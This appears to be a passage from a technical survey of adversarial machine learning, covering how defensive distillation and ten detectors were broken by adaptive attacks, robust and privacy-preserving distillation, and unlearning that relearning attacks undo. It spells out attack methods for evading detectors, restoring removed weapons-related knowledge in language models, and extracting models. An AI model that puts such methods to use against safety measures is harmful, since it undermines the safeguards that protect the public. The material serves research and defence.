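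One of their control experiments may have another explanation. They trained an MNIST model on fixed soft labels, with 0.9 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others, and the attack still succeeded 86% of the time. They concluded that distillation worked because of the teacher's information about similar classes. But assuming the model trained at the usual temperature of 1, it could fit those labels with a gap of only ln(90), or about 4.5, between the correct class's logit and the others. Its gradient would then have stayed large enough for the attack to use.

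### The repaired attack

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, made the score measurements above and used them to repair JSMA. The attack can compute its slopes from either the probabilities or the raw scores. The defence's designers had used the probabilities, whose slopes vanish.

Using the raw scores avoids the vanishing gradients, but the attack still fails because it treats changes in every class's score as equally important. If changing a pixel would raise the target's score by 10 and the least likely class's score by 15, the attack rejects that pixel, even though the unlikely class would still have a probability of practically zero. Distillation multiplies all the scores, which also enlarges these irrelevant differences.

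Carlini and Wagner took the probabilities after dividing the scores by T, and chose one pixel at a time instead of a pair. Their rule picks the pixel with the largest value of

2 × slope of p_t − sum over all classes j of slope of pⱼ

where t is the target class. The probabilities always add up to 1, so the sum is zero and the rule simply picks the pixel that most raises the target's probability.

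The original attack succeeded 0.45% of the time on an MNIST model distilled at T = 100. The repaired attack succeeded 96.4% of the time on that model, changing 36.4 pixels on average, and 86% of the time on an ordinary model, changing 45 pixels on average. These results remove the evidence that distillation strengthened the model. They do not show that distillation weakened it, because, as the paper notes, the repaired attack was adjusted to suit distilled networks.

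### Stronger attacks and the effect of temperature

The repair depends on knowing that the scores are too large. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, a longer paper, developed attacks that avoid the problem from the start. For a target class t, the main one looks for the change δ that minimises

‖δ‖² + c × f(x + δ), with f(x′) = max( highest score among the other classes − z_t , −κ )

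The first term keeps the change small. The second falls as the target's raw score rises relative to the highest other score, and κ sets the margin by which the target's score should exceed it. Because f uses raw scores, it has a usable gradient however confident the model is. The attack searches for the smallest c that works, and this search also adjusts for the scale of the scores.

They tried seven versions of f before choosing this one. On an ordinary MNIST model with randomly chosen targets, the three versions based on differences in probability or on the target's probability alone succeeded only 44% to 55% of the time, while the chosen version always succeeded under the same constraint on pixel values. Such attacks therefore already had a weakness, which distillation made worse.

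The first attack, which uses the formula above, measures the change by Euclidean distance. The second minimises the number of changed pixels by running the first repeatedly, each time freezing the pixel that contributes least. The third minimises the largest change to any value by penalising changes above a threshold and lowering that threshold step by step.

All three attacks succeeded on 100% of the images, against both distilled and ordinary models. The table shows the average size of the change with random targets, for ordinary models and models distilled at T = 100.

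| Measure of the change | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pixels changed | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| Euclidean distance | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Largest change to one value | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner say that distillation added almost no value. This slightly understates its effect on CIFAR-10, where two of the three measures rose by about 80%. But even the larger figure of 0.023 is about 6/255, below the limit of 8/255 that researchers usually allow an attacker on this dataset.

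They then varied the temperature from 1 to 100 on MNIST. JSMA's success fell steeply as the temperature rose, as its designers had reported. With the new attack, the average distance to an adversarial example had almost no relationship with temperature (a correlation of −0.05). If a high temperature had made the model smoother, the distance should have grown.

Carlini and Wagner could not explain one of their results. The fast gradient sign method initially failed on distilled models because the gradient was zero, but it still failed after they divided the scores by T. This failure is weak evidence for the defence, since the method takes only one step and often fails anyway. On their ordinary MNIST model, it reached a randomly chosen target only 42% of the time, even with no limit on the size of the step.

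*Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) reports that simpler attacks, older than Carlini and Wagner's, also get past defensive distillation, and argues that the method is inherently unable to stop attacks that aim for a particular label. The softmax suggests a reason, since it still gives such attacks a strong gradient. They minimise −ln p_t, where p_t is the probability the model assigns to the target label, and the slope of this loss with respect to the target's score is p_t − 1. When the model is certain of another class, p_t is nearly 0, so the slope is nearly −1, close to its greatest possible magnitude. The slope is lost only if the program rounds p_t to zero before taking its logarithm.

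### Transfer from undefended models

An attacker can also fool a distilled model without using its gradient. Carlini and Wagner built adversarial examples on an ordinary MNIST model and varied κ, which controls how confidently that model misclassifies them. Between two ordinary models, each trained on half of the data, nearly all the examples transferred once κ reached about 20. Against a distilled model, the attack needed more confident examples, but 100% of them transferred at κ = 40.

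Papernot and colleagues also evaded their own defence, using a substitute model in their work on black-box attacks. Later that year, the survey *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) extended the lesson to every defence that masks gradients. Label-only attacks work too. Brendel and colleagues succeeded against distilled models with the Boundary Attack, and therefore concluded that distillation does not significantly increase robustness.

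### The 2017 revision

Papernot and McDaniel, who helped design defensive distillation, accepted these findings in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017). They write that attackers can evade the original method by transferring adversarial examples from a substitute model or by using optimisation attacks such as Carlini and Wagner's, and they attribute the second weakness to gradient masking. Their revised method keeps the temperature at 1 throughout, which removes the cause of the saturation.

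The new teacher passes on its uncertainty instead of its probabilities. Dropout, a training technique that switches off random neurons, stays on while the teacher processes each training image 20 times. The variance of its raw scores, σ(x), measures how unsure it is. The student gets an extra "outlier" class, and its training label for image x is

correct class: 1 − α × σ(x)/σ_max

outlier class: α × σ(x)/σ_max

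with zero for every other class. Here σ_max is the largest variance on any training image, and α was 0.9. An image with a tenth of the maximum variance gets 0.91 for its correct class and 0.09 for "outlier", while the most uncertain image gets 0.1 and 0.9. A further term in the loss, meant to counter very small changes, depends on the gap between the correct score and the highest wrong one. The defence succeeds if the student gives an adversarial example its original label or calls it an outlier.

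They tested this only on MNIST. The student classified 97.28% of unattacked digits correctly, compared with 98.41% for an ordinary model, and rejected fewer than 1% as outliers. Three attacks, including Carlini and Wagner's, fooled the ordinary model 90.8% to 96.0% of the time. Against the student, the two older attacks mostly failed when the Euclidean size of the change was below 4, but Carlini and Wagner's still succeeded when κ was between 2 and 2.5.

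To check for masking, Papernot and McDaniel also built adversarial examples on substitute models, both defended and undefended, and found error rates similar to those of the direct attacks. This is better evidence than the original paper had, but they used existing attacks, not ones designed to get around the outlier class, and they call the evaluation preliminary. The revised method drops both the temperature and the soft labels for similar classes, so it has more in common with a detector than with the 2015 defence.

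### Tests on text classifiers

Soll, Hinz and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Defensive Distillation For Defending Text Processing Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples*, applied the original method to two text tasks, sorting news articles into four categories and classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The attack deletes, inserts or replaces words, starting with the word that has the largest gradient. In one case, inserting the word "Yukos" into a report on an Olympic basketball game changed its predicted category from sports to world news.

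They distilled models at temperatures of 10, 20, 30 and 40, and the table gives the range across these. For the last row, they used an ordinary model to build the adversarial examples, then tested them on the distilled models and on a retrained ordinary model.

| | News, ordinary | News, distilled | Reviews, ordinary | Reviews, distilled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy without an attack | 75.9% | 72.8–74.4% | 88.5% | 78.0–82.5% |
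| Attack success rate | 98.2% | 97.2–98.1% | 98.4% | 96.1–97.4% |
| Average number of changes | 3.52 | 3.94–4.47 | 14.76 | 17.31–19.29 |
| Success of transferred examples | 36.9% | 32.3–33.7% | 25.0% | 19.9–25.3% |

On reviews, distillation lowered accuracy by at least six points and the attack's success rate by at most 2.3 points. It did not produce the false robustness seen on images, possibly because this attack uses the gradient only to decide which word to try next. A poor gradient would then lead to wasted changes but not to failure, which fits the modest rise in the number of changes. The networks were small and the attack was free to change a text's meaning, so the results are weak evidence about larger language models.

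### The method in 2025 and 2026

Recent surveys still list defensive distillation, usually with a warning. *Quantum-Enhanced Adversarial Robustness in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that researchers no longer consider it a reliable defence on its own. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends combining it with adversarial training and detection. Such a combination may well be robust, but its designers would have to show that the other defences do worse without distillation before crediting it with any of that robustness.

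Some surveys are more favourable. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) presents the fall in attack success from 95% to under 0.5% as a remarkable improvement, and attributes it to the 10³⁰-fold reduction in gradients that the original paper reported. Carlini and Wagner traced those figures to oversized scores. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) acknowledges that the method is weak against adaptive attacks but calls it feasible against black-box noise and universal perturbations, which are single changes that fool a model on many images. The experiments with substitutes and with the Boundary Attack count against its use for black-box noise. Its use against universal perturbations would need a separate test, with perturbations built on an undefended model.

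Other researchers have used the name "defensive distillation" for modified versions of the method. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) describes one that adds adversarial examples to the distillation, weighting those from successive stages of an attack. This version resembles robust distillation, in which a student learns from an adversarially trained teacher. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "distillation defence" in an unrelated sense, for measures meant to stop outsiders from training their own models on a model's answers.

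## Other uses of distillation: robustness, privacy and removal of knowledge

The teacher in defensive distillation was an ordinary network, so it had no robustness for the student to learn. In other uses of distillation, developers choose the teacher for something the student should inherit or lack. Robust distillation uses an adversarially trained teacher, whose robustness the student should inherit. In distillation for privacy, the student is meant to learn the teacher's task without revealing individual records in the teacher's training data. In distillation after unlearning, it should learn everything from the teacher except the knowledge that the developer has suppressed. Distillation can also mean copying someone else's model by training a student on its answers, in which case the student belongs to an attacker.

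### Passing on robustness

Adversarial training works best on large networks, which are often too slow for a phone. Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, therefore trained small networks to imitate large robust ones. Their method, ARD, looks for student weights that minimise

average over x of [ α t² × KL(S(x + δ), T(x)) + (1 − α) × loss(S(x), y) ]

S and T are the student's and the teacher's probabilities at temperature t, and KL measures how far apart they are, as in TRADES. δ is the change within the limit that most raises the student's loss, and ARD approximates this change with ten steps of PGD. The student is trained to match, on the attacked image, the teacher's output on the clean one. Goldblum and colleagues mostly set α to 1, which removes the second term and leaves adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities in place of the correct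 label.

The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. The student is always MobileNetV2, which is designed for phones and has about 5% as many parameters as the WideResNet teacher.

| Teacher | Teacher | Student, distilled on clean images | Student, ARD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 0.0% | 0.0% | 44.61% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 44.46% | 38.21% | 50.22% |
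| WideResNet, TRADES | 56.61% | 21.69% | 50.42% |

MobileNetV2 scored 46.90% after adversarial training without a teacher. A good teacher therefore added about 3.5 points, and most of the student's robustness came from the attacks during training. Even a teacher with no robustness produced a 44.61% student under ARD. More surprisingly, the middle column shows that a student trained only on clean images acquired most of the ResNet-18's robustness. This doesn't happen reliably, as the more robust WideResNet passed on much less. On CIFAR-100, a WideResNet with 28.36% robust accuracy produced a student with 1.30% when distilled on clean images and 27.64% under ARD.

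Training with adversarially robust distillation (ARD) took about 41 hours on one graphics card, as long as adversarial training, while distillation on clean images took 5 hours. ARD saves computation after training, because the student needs about 1.4% of the arithmetic that its WideResNet teacher needs per image.

None of this depends on masking, because the oversized raw scores of defensive distillation don't arise. Goldblum and colleagues' teachers were trained at the ordinary temperature, and ARD divides both models' scores by the same t, so the student learns to match scores of ordinary size. Temperature therefore makes little difference. Distilling the robust ResNet-18 on clean images gave 35.44% at t = 1 and 38.65% at t = 100. As a control, students of the ordinary teacher were distilled at t = 30, and the same PGD attack fooled them on every image, so distillation at that temperature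 had not disabled the attack. The WideResNet's ARD student kept 49.98% accuracy after 1,000 steps of PGD, barely less than after 20 steps.

#### Robust teachers with weak students

Lee and Chung (2025) found in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* that a more robust teacher often doesn't produce a more robust student. They distilled four models from RobustBench into a ResNet-18 using RSLAD, a successor to ARD, and tested all the models with AutoAttack. The last column gives the share of training images on which an attack computed on the student also pushes the teacher towards the answer it gives when attacked directly.

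| Teacher | Teacher's robust accuracy | Student's robust accuracy | Attacks that transfer to the teacher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 56.94% | 52.21% | 98.1% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 64.20% | 50.94% | 67.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 63.38% | 41.08% | 14.9% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 44.07% | 19.9% |

The weakest teacher produced the strongest student. The last teacher has the highest robust accuracy on RobustBench, yet its student did worse than a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES and no teacher (46.46%). The two teachers in the lower rows stay very confident on images that fool the student, so their soft labels are almost the same as ordinary labels. Their students overfit, and robust accuracy on test images peaks during training and then falls by 5 to 7 points.

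Lee and Chung's remedy, SAAD, weights each training image by the entropy of the teacher's probabilities p on the student's attacked image:

weight = − sum over classes of p × ln p

If the teacher assigns two classes probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the weight is 0.056. If it assigns them 0.6 and 0.4, the weight is 0.67, so the image with the less certain prediction counts twelve times as much. SAAD applies these weights to a loss based on Lee, Cho and Kim (2023), *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation*, which also trains the student's input gradient to match the teacher's. The weighting raised the student's accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.94% to 50.34% with the strongest teacher, and from 44.76% to 50.35% with WideResNet-28-10.

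They also ran three gradient-free query attacks on the second of these students. Its accuracy stayed between 55.47% and 60.00%, well above the 50.35% under AutoAttack, so there was no sign of gradient masking.

In a second paper, *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) report that confident teachers do harm on particular images. They trained 60 ResNet-18 models by six methods and found 5,217 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images that none of the models learned robustly. For a much larger network the number was 1,559. A large teacher can thus be rightly confident about an image whose robust features a small student cannot represent. For a simplified two-layer network, they prove that a student taught by a confident teacher, but not by an unsure one, fits the label of such an image by memorising random noise in it, which leaves the student open to attack.

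Across five distillation methods, students of a confident teacher averaged 40.68% accuracy under AutoAttack, while students of a less confident one averaged 50.59%. The best method with the confident teacher (43.91%) did worse than the worst method with the other (48.66%), so the choice of teacher mattered more than the choice of method. The same was true of SAAD. With a well-suited teacher it reached 52.69%, barely more than the 52.55% of the same method without weighting, and both scores were higher than SAAD's score with RobustBench's strongest model as teacher. Robust distillation produces real robustness in small networks, but its best students remain about 20 points behind the best large model.

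### Hiding the training records

Distillation can help protect private training records. The developer trains a teacher on the records, uses it to label other, non-sensitive inputs, and deploys a student trained only on those inputs and their labels. The student therefore cannot reveal more about the records than the teacher would.

A developer without harmless inputs can have the teacher label its own training data. *Mitigating Membership Inference Attacks by Self-Distillation Through a Novel Ensemble Architecture* (2021) does this with SELENA, a defence whose teacher is a group of models that each train on part of the data. For any input, SELENA combines the outputs of only the models that did not train on it, so the group's outputs for training records are similar to those for new ones. Its designers proved that this defeats a large family of membership inference attacks, but they found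 adaptive attacks that still worked, so they distilled the group into a single student for deployment. They report losing at most 3.9% in accuracy.

*Students Parrot Their Teachers* (Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) tested distillation alone, without such a group of models. It adapted LiRA, a leading membership inference attack. The attacker trains many "shadow" models, half of them with a given record and half without, and fits one bell curve to each half's scores for that record. The attacker then checks under which curve the target model's score is more likely. If the curves centre on 8 (with the record) and 5 (without), both with a standard deviation of 1, a score of 7.5 is about 20 times as likely under the first, so the record was probably in the training data. In the paper's strongest attack, every shadow teacher was distilled into a shadow student, so that the curves were fitted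 to scores from distilled models.

Distillation lowered the attack's average success but gave some records little protection. For 5% of the records, the attack's accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 5 on the Purchase dataset and 4 on Texas. Records that were easy to identify from the teacher also tended to be easy to identify from the student.

The teacher's predictions on other inputs can leak information about its private training records. Jagielski and colleagues could tell with 73% accuracy whether a CIFAR-10 image of a red parrot was in the teacher's training data, using a model's predictions on ten different images. Two of the ten showed birds. Others had similar red tones, and a teacher trained on the parrot rated them as slightly bird-like. Removing near-duplicates of the private records from the student's data reduces this leak but does not eliminate it. Distillation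 also did little to protect the student's own training data, or the private records when teacher and student shared a dataset.

Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, tested SELENA and four other defences that lack formal guarantees. They object to the usual practice of averaging an attack's success over all records. Their example is a hypothetical defence that reveals whether one particular person is in the data and nothing about anyone else. In a test on 50,000 records, the attack's true positive rate would exceed its false positive rate by at most 1 in 50,000, so the defence would look almost perfect even though that person has no privacy.

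They therefore planted "canaries", records that mimic the most vulnerable ones, and measured leakage on those alone, using a version of LiRA adapted to each defence. The original evaluations had understated the leakage by about a factor of ten. Aerni and colleagues also trained a model with DP-SGD, a common form of differentially private training that adds noise at each step. They used so little noise that the model had no meaningful formal guarantee, but this let it match the defences' accuracy of at least 88% on CIFAR-10. It still leaked less than any of the five defences. The designers of those defences had compared them only with DP-SGD models below 80% accuracy, which made their trade-off between privacy and accuracy look better than it was.

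People with unusual records are most at risk because models memorise outliers most, and distillation protects many of these people least. Jagielski and colleagues suggest making the teacher itself more private, for example with differentially private training, and using distillation as an additional protection.

### Removing knowledge for good

Unlearning is meant to remove a capability, such as knowledge useful for building weapons, from a trained language model. The usual methods fine-tune the model until it performs badly on that subject. In a relearning attack, an attacker trains the model further and often restores the capability in a few steps. Unlearning can therefore hide a capability from simple tests without removing it, just as gradient masking can hide a model's weaknesses from simple attacks.

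Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed that suppressing knowledge more thoroughly does not stop a model from relearning it quickly. They trained one small language model on English and Korean, and another, the "oracle", on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle until the two gave almost identical outputs in both languages. The bilingual model still relearned Korean much faster than the oracle learned it. A student that started from random weights and imitated the same oracle learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. Since the two imitators had given similar outputs before this retraining, the difference lay in the weights that the bilingual model had kept.

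Developers don't have an oracle, so the next experiments used an unlearned model as the teacher. In one, the goal was to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. It used MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all possible outputs on the unwanted subject. MaxEnt cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 86.75% to 1.25%, and on addition and subtraction from 87.5% to 79.5%. Lee and colleagues then distilled this model into a student that started from random weights. On multiplication problems the student had only the teacher's useless answers to learn from, and it relearned the skill far more slowly than the teacher did. How well this works depends on the teacher. Another unlearning method left 61.5% accuracy on the wanted skills and 6.75% on the unwanted ones, and the student distilled from that model resisted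 relearning less.

#### The cost of a fresh start

Training a student from random weights takes a great deal of computation. A cheaper version, UNDO, damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. Each weight becomes

new weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α × β × random noise

Lee and colleagues used α = 0.6 and β = 0.1 in their main comparison. With these values, an old weight of 0.50 and a noise value of 0.20 give a new weight of 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.06 × 0.20 = 0.212. Distillation from the undamaged model continues until the student recovers at least 95% of that model's performance on the wanted skills, or has gone through the training data once. A higher α slows relearning of the removed knowledge, but the repair takes more computation.

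The researchers attacked each model by retraining it for 500 steps at each of ten learning rates, and judged it by the most successful attack. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted retraining as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It needed 60–80% of the computation used to train that model, and labels for 0.01% of the training data. A developer who already plans to distil a model to make it cheaper to run would need little extra computation to apply unlearning first.

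The results on a realistic task were weaker. WMDP is a set of questions used as a proxy for knowledge useful in building weapons of mass destruction. UNDO slowed relearning of WMDP's biology and cybersecurity material in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, but scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, were 4.88% lower on average. Other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they distilled on too little text, equal to only 0.015% of the model's original training data. Developers could use more, but these experiments have not shown that this would fix the problem. Even at its best, the method produces a model that relearns as slowly as one that never knew the subject, so an attacker with suitable material and enough computation can still teach it.

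### The same procedure as an attack

Distillation requires only the teacher's answers, not its weights, its training data or its owner's consent, so a customer can distil a commercial model as its developer would to make a smaller version. This is model extraction, which some AI companies say they have faced on a large scale. Jagielski and colleagues point out that the target is the teacher and the attacker's copy is the student. The answers can give the copy the target's skill and possibly some of its robustness, since Goldblum and colleagues' students acquired robustness from answers to clean images alone. The answers also carry traces of private records, so an attacker can run membership inference on the copy without sending the target any more queries. But the copy also leaks information about its own training inputs, which are the attacker's queries. An owner who has kept those queries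 may therefore be able to tell whether a suspect model was trained on the answers to them.

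## Detecting a single malicious input

A detector examines each input, or the model's reaction to it, and rejects whatever looks suspicious. It only has to notice an attack, whereas adversarial training and robust distillation try to make the model give the right answer despite one. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) gives the example of an autonomous drone that returns to its base when it detects an adversarial input. An online service could use the same signal to find and exclude malicious customers.

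### Classification with a third answer

An ordinary classifier's answer is either right or wrong, but a classifier with a detector can also answer "reject". Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, counts such a system f as robust on an image x with true label y if

f(x) = y, and f(x̂) is either y or "reject" for every x̂ within distance ε of x

Under the first condition, rejecting an ordinary image is an error, so a system can't score well by rejecting everything. The second condition is weaker than the one for robust accuracy, which requires the correct label under every permitted change. If an attacker alters a picture of a cat, the detector doesn't have to identify the cat. Many researchers therefore assumed that detection was the easier problem.

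Accuracy alone is a poor measure of a detector's usefulness. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) note that a detector with 60% accuracy might catch many attacks with no false positives, or catch most attacks but also flag many harmless images. They recommend reporting at least the share of attacks caught at a false positive rate of 1%, since somebody has to handle every false alert.

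### Three kinds of detector

One approach is to train a second classifier to recognise adversarial examples. Grosse and others instead built the detector into the original model. They trained a digit classifier, made an adversarial example from each training image, and gave these examples a new eleventh label, "adversarial". They then trained the model again on the original images and the adversarial examples.

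Another approach is a statistical test on the image or on the network's internal signals. Feinman and others used kernel density estimation. If the model labels an image x as t, the detector compares x with the training images s that have the same label:

density(x) = average over s of exp( −‖h(x) − h(s)‖² / σ² )

Here h is the output of the network's last hidden layer, and σ sets how quickly a training image's contribution falls with distance. (Carlini and Wagner print the formula without the minus sign, which would make distant images count most.) An ordinary image of a cat should produce an h close to those of other cat images. An image of a dog that the model mistakes for a cat may produce an h that is unusual for a cat. The detector rejects an image if its density falls below a threshold.

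Xu and colleagues compare the model's predictions for an input before and after feature squeezing, which removes detail that the model doesn't need. For example, it might store each colour at a lower precision or replace each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. Squeezing should barely change the prediction for an ordinary image, but it may undo an attacker's small changes. The detector's score is the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, which ranges from 0 to 2.

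Suppose a model gives an ordinary picture probabilities of 0.90 for "cat", 0.08 for "dog" and 0.02 for "frog". After squeezing, the probabilities are 0.85, 0.12 and 0.03, so the score is 0.05 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.10. An adversarial version might get 0.05, 0.93 and 0.02 before squeezing and 0.80, 0.17 and 0.03 after, for a score of 1.52. The threshold on CIFAR-10 was 1.14, so the detector would accept the first picture and reject the second.

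The detector applies several squeezers and uses the highest score. Xu and colleagues set the threshold using only ordinary images, so that at most about 5% of them exceeded it, and then tested eleven attacks made without knowledge of the defence. The detector caught 98.2% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST, 84.5% on CIFAR-10 and 85.9% on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the rate varied widely by attack, from every example for Carlini and Wagner's Euclidean attack to 55.0% for an iterative version of the fast gradient sign method and 20.8% for the single-step version. This may be because Carlini and Wagner's attack is designed to find the smallest change that works, which squeezing easily removes, whereas the other two make larger changes.

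Xu and colleagues wrote that robustness against adaptive attackers needed further study. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports that existing attacks at stronger settings easily evade the combined detector with minimal visible distortion.

### Ten detectors and three levels of knowledge

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detection methods from seven papers against attackers with three levels of knowledge:

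- A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that a detector exists and attacks the undefended classifier.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector's parameters and tries to fool it together with the classifier.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how its designers trained it, but has neither its parameters nor its exact training data. This attacker trains a similar detector, attacks that one and hopes that the examples transfer.

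Six of the ten methods did much worse than their designers believed even against the zero-knowledge attacker, and none withstood the perfect-knowledge attacker. Carlini and Wagner say they also broke all ten with limited knowledge. They describe separate limited-knowledge experiments for only five, but several of the others had already failed against the zero-knowledge attacker.

The table gives their main results. Each distance is the average Euclidean size of the change needed to fool the system, first without the detector and then with it.

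| Detector | Zero-knowledge attack | Perfect-knowledge attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra "adversarial" class | Caught 98.5% on MNIST; on CIFAR-10, 70% with 40% false positives | MNIST distance 2.05 to 2.26 |
| Separate classifier, applied to images | Caught 98% on MNIST; on CIFAR-10, 70% with 40% false positives | MNIST distance 2.05 to 2.31 |
| Separate classifier, applied to inner layers | Caught 81% on CIFAR-10 with 28% false positives | CIFAR-10 distance 0.169 to 0.227 |
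| Principal components of the image | Worked on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10 | Failed |
| Classifier limited to the main components | Not reported | Easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network |
| Principal components of inner layers | First stage caught 62% on MNIST with 37% false positives | Had already failed |
| Statistical comparison of two sets of images | Found no difference | Had already failed |
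| Kernel density | Worked on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10 | MNIST distance 2.05 to 3.81 |
| Dropout uncertainty | Caught 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 | MNIST distance 2.05 to 3.68; about five times larger on CIFAR-10 |
| Blurring | Undid 80% of low-confidence attacks | No increase |

#### A signal that came from the dataset

The detector based on principal components shows how a real difference between adversarial examples and ordinary images can mislead. Principal components are the directions in which a set of images varies, ranked by how much it varies along each. On MNIST, adversarial examples used the lowest-ranked components far more than ordinary digits did, so a detector could tell the two apart.

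The cause was that MNIST's creators centred each digit on a larger black grid, so the border pixels of ordinary images are almost always exactly zero. The lowest-ranked components consist mostly of these pixels, which typical attacks change slightly. An attacker who leaves the border unchanged removes the signal. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no such border, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between ordinary and adversarial images.

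Kernel density also failed to carry over to CIFAR-10, where the adversarial example had a higher density than the original image 80% of the time. A test that flags the lower-density image would therefore usually flag the original.

#### Attacking the classifier and detector as one model

To defeat a separate detection network, Carlini and Wagner combined it with the classifier into a single model that has one more class than the original. The first N classes keep the classifier's raw scores, and the extra class gets

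(z_D + 1) × highest raw score of the classifier

where z_D is the detector's raw score, positive for "adversarial" and negative for "natural". If the classifier's highest score is 6 and z_D is 0.5, the extra class scores 9 and wins. If z_D is −0.5, it scores 3 and loses. An image that the combined model assigns to the attacker's chosen class therefore fools the classifier and passes the detector. Their usual attack on this combined model succeeded every time. The detector had caught 98% of attacks that ignored it, yet evading it took only about 10% more distortion on MNIST.

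The formula keeps the extra score on the same scale as the others because the attack has to balance the size of the change against its effect on the scores. This balance mattered in the test of the dropout detector, which runs the network many times with dropout on and rejects an image if the predictions vary too much. When Carlini and Wagner combined its score with the classifier in the same way, the detector still caught 60% of the examples, and they would have reported it as fairly robust had they stopped there. They found that the scales no longer matched, so they replaced the combined model with a loss summed over several copies of the network, each with a different fixed set of neurons switched off. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

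Dropout was the only one of the ten methods that they did not consider completely broken. An attacker with full knowledge needed changes about as large as one who had to rely on transfer. But on CIFAR-10 the changes were still invisible after a fivefold increase in distance from the original image. On MNIST, an attack with limited knowledge succeeded 90% of the time, or 98% if the attacker accepted 15% more distortion.

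Combining several weak detectors does not necessarily make a system much harder to attack. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested two defences whose components were meant to complement each other and a third that combined three independent methods. An adaptive attacker fooled all three with low distortion.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

A year after the ten-detector study, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, proposed a statistical measure that seemed to do better. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimates how many dimensions the data fill around a point. In a plane, doubling the radius of a circle multiplies its area by four. In ten dimensions, doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 1,024, so most of a point's neighbours lie near the outer edge. The estimate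 uses the distances r₁, …, r_k from a point to its k nearest neighbours:

LID = −1 / [ (1/k) × sum over i of ln(rᵢ / r_k) ]

Four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give an LID of 1.7, while four at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give 12.5.

Ma and colleagues expected ordinary images to lie on a low-dimensional surface in the space of all possible images. An attack can change every pixel, so it should push an image off that surface into a region with higher local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). They measured LID at every layer of the network, using samples of 100 ordinary images, and trained a simple classifier on the results. They evaluated the classifier by AUC, the probability that it rates a random adversarial example as more suspicious than a random harmless image. On CIFAR-10, the AUC was 98.94% for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 82.38% for the fast gradient method.

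They also tried an adaptive attack that added the LID score to the loss. It failed on every image against the full detector, and on 95.7% of CIFAR-10 images and all MNIST images against a version that used only one layer. They concluded that including LID in the attacker's objective did not make detection harder. They presented LID mainly as a way to study adversarial examples and left robust detection to future work.

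This attack could change the image by any amount, so its failure was one of the warning signs of a poor search. Athalye and colleagues attributed the failure to changes in which neighbours are nearest. The gradient shows how to change an image's distances to its current neighbours, but its nearest neighbours may be different once the image has moved.

They ignored the detector and, without needing to repair the attack, made adversarial examples that the undefended classifier got wrong with high confidence. At ε = 0.015, these reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 2%, and the detector classified 97% of them as harmless, compared with 98% of unaltered test images. Ma and colleagues had run their attacks at default settings, where Carlini and Wagner's attack stops soon after an image crosses the decision boundary. Their detector had probably learned to recognise images near a boundary, which have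 neighbours from several classes. High-confidence examples lie deeper in the region of the wrong class.

Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, found that LID was also ineffective against adversarial examples made on a different network. Neither this transfer attack nor the high-confidence attack used information about the detector.

### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

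Before anyone attacks a detector, its reported results may already give a reason for doubt. Tramèr proved that a detector that is robust at distance ε can serve as a classifier that is robust at ε/2. The classifier handles an input x̂ as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it accepts the input, return its label.
2. If it rejects the input, search all the points within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and return the label of that point.
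3. If there is no such point, return a random label.

To see why this works, suppose that the detector is robust on an image x and that an attacker has changed x by at most ε/2 to make x̂. The original image is then within ε/2 of x̂, and the detector accepts it, so the search always has something to find. It may find a different accepted point x′ instead. The distance d from x to that point is limited by

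d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

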